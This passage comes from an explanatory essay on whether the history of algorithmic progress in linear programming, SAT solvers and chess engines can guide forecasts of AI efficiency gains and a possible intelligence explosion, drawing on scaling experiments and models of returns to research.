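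The LSTM curve may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, but few have done the same for LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. In the team's own work, removing a recommended technique for preventing overfitting lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings made LSTMs improve faster with scale, the estimated advantage of Transformers would shrink most at large budgets.

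Still, the experiments are good evidence that the efficiency factor grows with compute over the range they cover. The Rosetta Stone method could not have detected this, because it assumes that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. Its developers say they had too little data to test the assumption.

### Better algorithms or better data

If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress came from data. Developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms were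 starting to contribute more in 2025, including a new optimizer and larger changes to model designs.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tests the claim with a crossed design like the one for old and new SAT solvers. It combines model recipes, from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, with data sets from different years. The oldest data set, OpenWebText from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on much more of the web and uses a trained classifier to choose text that should improve the model.

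The article's title gives its main result, but the article includes a warning against concluding that work on models mattered much less. One reason is that a recipe whose advantage grows with compute will look less important in a small test than in a large training run.

Another comparison suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which most older web data sets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new data set. The comparison covers filtered web text but not distillation or synthetic data, which may have improved efficiency much more. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than inventions that need larger compute budgets. Both probably matter, and nobody has yet measured them together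 at the scale of leading models.

### What solver tests can check

Anyone can check the answer to a linear program. In the delivery example, the prices of €20 and €160 prove that no plan costs less than €1,560. Two solvers that reach this answer have done the same job, so their running times are comparable. Language models are harder to compare, because two models with the same benchmark score may have very different abilities. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark and worse on an image-based geography test than would be expected from their overall capability.

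Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, much as solver companies tune to public instances. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing how capable models appeared on benchmarks whose scores leading AI companies publish and on other benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, a difference that could be due to chance and equals less than three months of frontier progress. But with the researchers' value for k, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in training compute, so even slight tuning could noticeably affect an estimate of efficiency.

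The choice of scale also matters. If one model answers 98 per cent of questions correctly and another 99 per cent, the gap looks negligible, but the second makes half as many errors. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute under the Chinchilla law. It also proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing, provided both benefit from better algorithms and hardware. On measures without an upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may never close.

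Solver tests have a similar problem when nearly every instance is easy, but testers can add harder instances and rerun the old programs. That is often impossible with AI models because many developers don't disclose their training compute or release their models. Outsiders can't retrain these models or vary one component at a time, so the most controlled experiments use models thousands of times smaller than the ones people most want to understand.

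## Arguments from these histories to AI

Forecasters have drawn at least six arguments about AI from the history of solvers, simulations and game programs. Each relies on a resemblance between AI research and the older fields, and some of these resemblances are much better supported than others.

### Expecting similar rates

The simplest argument uses progress in the older fields as a base rate for AI. Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Machine intelligence will also be software, so its algorithms might improve at a similar pace. She writes that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, might take about that long too. Matthew Barnett makes a similar comparison in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*,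 citing integer programming, satisfiability and chess.

One weakness is the choice of fields. In an online discussion of Grace's report, a commenter guessed that she had mostly picked problems with easily available data. Grace says that integer programming attracted attention because it had already become faster, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. Sherry and Thompson, who took their problems from textbooks, found a median gain of only 6 per cent a year at a problem size of 1,000. Grace's range is therefore probably too high for ordinary software.

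Her range looks too low for AI. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, or 41 per cent a year, her range implies gains of 19 to 41 per cent a year from algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for AI from 1.5-fold a year in small training runs to tenfold a year for all stages of training together. Even the lowest estimate, a gain of 50 per cent a year, is above the range implied by hers.

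Part of the discrepancy depends on what counts as hardware. Solver studies compare one old machine with one new one, but AI developers also buy many more machines, so training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is 68 to 79 per cent as large as this growth in compute, which is within Grace's range. A tenfold gain is about one and a half times as large. The base rate may therefore hold for AI if we compare algorithms with all the compute that developers use. But the base rate would then imply fast algorithmic progress only if spending on compute keeps rising quickly.

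Barnett adds that measurements on a single benchmark probably overstate general progress. A developer can do better on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by inventing a better learning method or by finding tricks that work only on ImageNet. Only the better method makes AI more efficient at other tasks.

### Expecting smooth progress

Grace also reports that improvements mostly came in small steps and formed fairly smooth curves. If AI develops the same way, one discovery is unlikely to put a single developer far ahead, and other people will have time to react.

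But many of the smooth curves in older fields are averages, while individual algorithm families and solvers such as CPLEX have improved in jumps. The argument therefore holds only if AI behaves like an average over many problems. This is somewhat plausible, because a language model's score covers many kinds of text and developers combine many changes in each new model.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives another reason why progress in language models has looked smooth. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and training runs grew gradually.

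So the date of a discovery can determine whether it causes a jump. In the earlier example, the two designs, with excess losses of C^(−1/15) and C^(−1/11), are equally good at the starting budget. The new one is 12 times as efficient at a thousand times that budget and about 150 times as efficient at a million times. A developer who finds it at the start gains nothing at first and then improves steadily. If nobody finds it until budgets have grown a millionfold, the whole 150-fold gain comes at once. Forethought similarly says that if the Transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a very bad first version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

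The smooth record is therefore only weak evidence against future jumps. A jump seems most likely where compute has grown faster than researchers could explore new designs.

### Plateaus and trends

Soon after most experts had declared linear programming software finished, its algorithms began to improve, averaging about 74 per cent a year from 1988 to 2002. Extending that rate to 2015 would have given a further speedup of about 1,300 times, but Bixby's figures imply only about 1.4 times. This history suggests that it isn't safe to extrapolate from either a slowdown or a run of fast progress in AI.

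Grace is more willing to rely on trends and writes that a trend that holds robustly over a range probably continues outside it. The LP example doesn't refute her, because LP is a single field, and its story is well known partly because the experts were wrong. A forecaster who expected improvements in Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families to become rarer after the 1970s would have been right.

Machine learning has also had an apparent plateau. In 2013 Grace wrote that gains in percentage accuracy had diminished steeply in several branches of the field over recent decades, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. AlexNet had appeared the year before, and the faster progress in vision turned out to be the better guide to later progress. The apparent plateau was also partly due to measuring progress in percentage accuracy. Grace points out that one percentage point probably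 adds more to the usefulness of translation software at 90 per cent accuracy than at 30 per cent.

A forecaster who sees AI progress slow down would need to know whether the field is near a limit. Progress on the standard Poisson problem slowed because multigrid had left little room for improvement. Linear programming stalled with no such limit in sight, and PDHG later made some large problems much faster to solve.

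### Unused ideas

CPLEX 6.5 became ten times as fast mainly by using ideas that researchers had published over about thirty years. If the AI literature contains a similar stock of unused ideas, developers could gain a lot without discovering anything new.

Such delays are common in software. A commenter on Grace's report cited JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. On the same hardware, Google's Chrome browser of July 2012 ran one set of tests 134 times as fast as the first version of Firefox, from 2002, a gain of about 64 per cent a year. Another commenter thought most of the speedup probably came from well-known techniques, which take a long time to apply to a new technology.

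AI probably has a smaller stock of unused published ideas, relative to what developers already use. Integer-programming vendors had done well for years with methods from the 1970s, whereas AI companies compete closely and have strong reasons to try published ideas. Gundlach and colleagues also found that many of those ideas yield less in combination than their separate gains suggest.

However, some ideas may remain unused because they look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a factor of 2. Forethought cites two other studies, one that put the gain at 7 for training runs of 10²² operations and another that put it at 20 for runs of 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. An idea can also help in small tests but not at scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, claims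 that filtering the training data helps small runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

AI agents could help work through the stock. In a test by the evaluation organization METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but that progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents seem to have used up the easy improvements quickly, which suggests a short burst of progress rather than a lasting change in its rate.

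Even a tenfold gain would matter less in AI than in integer programming. It is equivalent to almost 13 years of solver progress at 20 per cent a year, but only about two years of AI progress if efficiency triples every year.

### Dependence on hardware

The economist Robin Hanson found it odd that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, since large companies develop chips through tightly coordinated internal research, whereas many small groups develop algorithms and copy from each other. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), he looked for a common cause. He found it more plausible that better hardware lets researchers explore more ideas than that digital technologies simply improve quickly, since many of them don't. He later added that better hardware also lets researchers use known algorithms that require too much computing for small machines.

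Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress. The last column below works out what each would imply for a field whose computing power stopped growing:

| Source of progress | Example from the older fields | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical insights that developers can adopt quickly | Steepest-edge pricing in the simplex method | Progress continues as before |
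| Insights that help only on fast enough hardware | PDHG on graphics processors | Progress slows once developers have adopted the ideas that suit existing machines |
| Experiments that need a lot of computing | Fishtest runs for the chess engine Stockfish | Developers keep testing, but can no longer test more each year |

Barnett argues that only the second and third sources explain why the two rates are similar, because in both of them hardware progress drives algorithmic progress. If so, AI algorithms will improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. He calls this speculative and recommends accepting it only tentatively.

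The similarity is rather loose. Algorithmic gains in these histories range from almost nothing to more than 100 per cent a year, depending on the field, period and problem size, so there may be little coincidence to explain.

Hanson's version can be tested, because he predicted that algorithms for a single processor would improve more slowly as gains in single-processor speed slowed, while parallel algorithms would keep their pace. Linear programming seems to fit, since Koch and colleagues found much slower yearly gains in both machines and algorithms than Bixby had for an earlier period. But the later period produced no new linear programming method as important as the practical dual simplex or barrier methods, which could also explain the slower algorithmic gains. Improvements to textbook algorithms became rarer after the 1970s, when single processors still had many years of rapid gains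 ahead, so slower hardware can't be the only cause of slower algorithmic progress.

In AI, compute for experiments clearly matters, though nobody has measured its effect well. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guessed that a company with the same researchers but a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The commenter put the slowdown at a factor of 3.5 if AI did all the research, because the AI would also need chips for its own work.

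The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If it stopped growing, then after 16 months it would be a fifth of the size it would have reached had that growth continued. The commenter's first guess is that algorithms would then improve half as fast as they would have with the larger stock.

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each algorithmic innovation in a catalogue. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. But half of the innovations could still have been developed if each had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 processors. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

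Forethought expects a cap on the size of training runs to be more effective than earlier estimates implied. Using an early version of the figures by Gundlach and colleagues, it compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 (doubling about every 7 months) with only a 155-fold gain for training runs held at 10¹⁸ operations (doubling about every 13 months).

The two findings are compatible. Peter Barnett counted innovations, and half of the innovations may provide much less than half of the gain. A cap could also let researchers invent a design but prevent anyone from training a model large enough to benefit much from it.

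### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how strong this dependence could be. Let C stand for an AI system's capability, A for the quality of its algorithms and T for its training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T,

so doubling A always doubles C. In their alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T,

better algorithms help only until A reaches T:

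| A | T | Usual model | Compute-limited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, developers have algorithms that are too advanced for their computers. Further research adds nothing until they get more compute, so with T fixed at 100, capability cannot exceed T², or 10,000. If AI systems did the research here, they would soon stop becoming better researchers.

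Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case and give a counterargument. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their training runs kept growing. They had little reason to develop methods for computers they didn't have, and couldn't have tested them. By the same logic, if compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

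No experiment has tested how well such a redirected search would work. The evidence so far describes what researchers found while compute was growing. Forethought makes the related point that larger computers might allow algorithms that researchers can't usefully test today. If so, the rate of progress at today's scale may be a poor guide to the rate at a much larger scale, which could be faster or slower.

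### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reframes this as a question about returns, asking how much better an AI system gets at improving itself when it works on improving itself.

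He compares this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a chain reaction leads to an average of k new neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from later decay. Without those delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, could control it because he understood the physics. Someone who only watched the neutron count would not have known how much faster it could grow.

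Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI:

- With k below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress fizzles out. For example, suppose that w units of work produce a gain of log w, which the system adds to its next round of work. Starting from 1,000 units and using natural logarithms, the gains are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.
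- With k far above 1, a single system could improve itself very quickly, before anyone had time to build new chip factories.

He thinks answering the question requires models of the underlying causes, not analogies with past events. This is a serious objection to forecasting from solver histories, because those histories contain almost no such feedback.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether past returns to software research are high enough for an explosion in their 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues cite them and Erdil and colleagues for the finding that software progress does not accelerate without an additional feedback loop. AI systems that do research would provide that loop, and in the idea-production model, progress then accelerates if r is above 1.

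Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls such an acceleration more likely than not after full automation. It estimates that software improvements could multiply effective compute by about 10¹³ before reaching limits, which is about 43 doublings. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the time for all 43 depends on r:

| r | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 9,100 years |
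| 1 | 43 years |
| 1.2 | about 9 years |
| 2 | about 3.4 years |

All four values are within the 90 per cent interval that Erdil and colleagues estimated for linear programming. The solver record is therefore compatible with both an explosion in a few years and no explosion at all.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to the threshold at which progress sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, and estimated that each additional point takes about 17 per cent more training efficiency. With r = 1, each point must raise research effort by about the same proportion to reach the threshold, which they put at 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers reported being four times as productive with a later model. A fourfold gain over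 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

The result offers limited reassurance because it depends on r. If AI efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's recent best guess, while research effort tripled, r would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would exceed it. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, though they also expect AI to contribute more to research as models improve. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point, below both thresholds.

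Even if acceleration starts, bottlenecks could end it. Suppose training consists of two parts that take equal time, and AI can speed up only one. Making that part ten times as fast cuts the total time to 55 per cent, a speedup of about 1.8, and even an unlimited improvement could only double the overall speed. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary spurts of progress for both reasons. If better data explains much of the past progress, as Millidge argues, the supply of such data could be another limit.

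*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* cites Grace for the claim that software has diminishing returns when hardware stays constant. It models an AI system's intelligence as I = ln(SH), where S is software and H is hardware. Each added unit of S then raises I by less than the one before, but each doubling of S always adds about 0.69, so the conclusion depends partly on the choice of scale. Grace suggests measuring output on the same scale as input to judge whether self-improvement accelerates.

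### How AI differs from solvers

All six arguments treat progress on solvers and progress on AI as comparable, but the two differ in several ways.

A linear program from 1990 has the same optimum today, so any improvement in solving it is progress on a fixed task. AI developers keep moving on to harder tasks, so the measured gain depends on the performance level chosen for the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) contrasts two definitions: how much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the performance of 2024, and how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 need to match the performance of 2020.

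If both designs in the example are trained at a million times the starting budget, the old design would need about 150 times as much compute to match the new one. The new design could match the old one with 1/40 of the compute. The factor of 150 better measures what a leading developer gained, while the factor of 40 better measures how much less compute it takes to reproduce an older system.

Solver answers are also easy to check. A commenter on Grace's report recalled that researchers in automated planning once got about a tenfold speedup by translating their problems into satisfiability problems and running an ordinary solver. The translation is practical because anyone can check that a solution meets every condition. Another commenter noted that many physics simulations have no comparable check. Much of what people want from AI, such as good judgement or sound advice, is even harder to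 verify. Cunningham and colleagues expect self-sustaining acceleration first in tasks that a program can check, such as software, games and mathematics. Solver progress may therefore be a fair guide to AI progress only on those tasks.

Mathematicians have proved how much improvement is still possible on some older problems, such as sorting. Claude Shannon's information theory also sets a limit on how far a program can compress data without losing any of it. Some fast methods already approach that limit, so a commenter on Grace's report expected no dramatic progress in compression.

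Language models have something similar in the constant E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. But E is an estimate from fitted curves, not a proven bound. Even an exact value would not give the least compute needed to reach a given loss above E, so nobody can calculate how much more efficient AI could become.

Finally, AI research budgets are much larger and grow much faster. The number of people publishing on linear programming doubled about every 9.5 years, whereas staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. These companies also use far more computing for research than for their final products. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. AI's yearly gains are higher than those of linear programming, but on Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions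 they are no larger relative to the growth in research effort, so they don't mean that AI's problems are easier.

If research effort stopped growing, progress would also slow much sooner in AI than in linear programming. When effort has tripled every year, all past work equals only about 11 months of work at the current level. With r = 1 and λ = 1, AI efficiency would take 11 months to double after the freeze, up from 7.6 months before it, and the next doubling would take 22 months. In linear programming, past work equals about 14 years of work at the current level. A freeze there would slow progress so gradually that forecasters might not notice for a decade, whereas in AI they would probably notice within two years.
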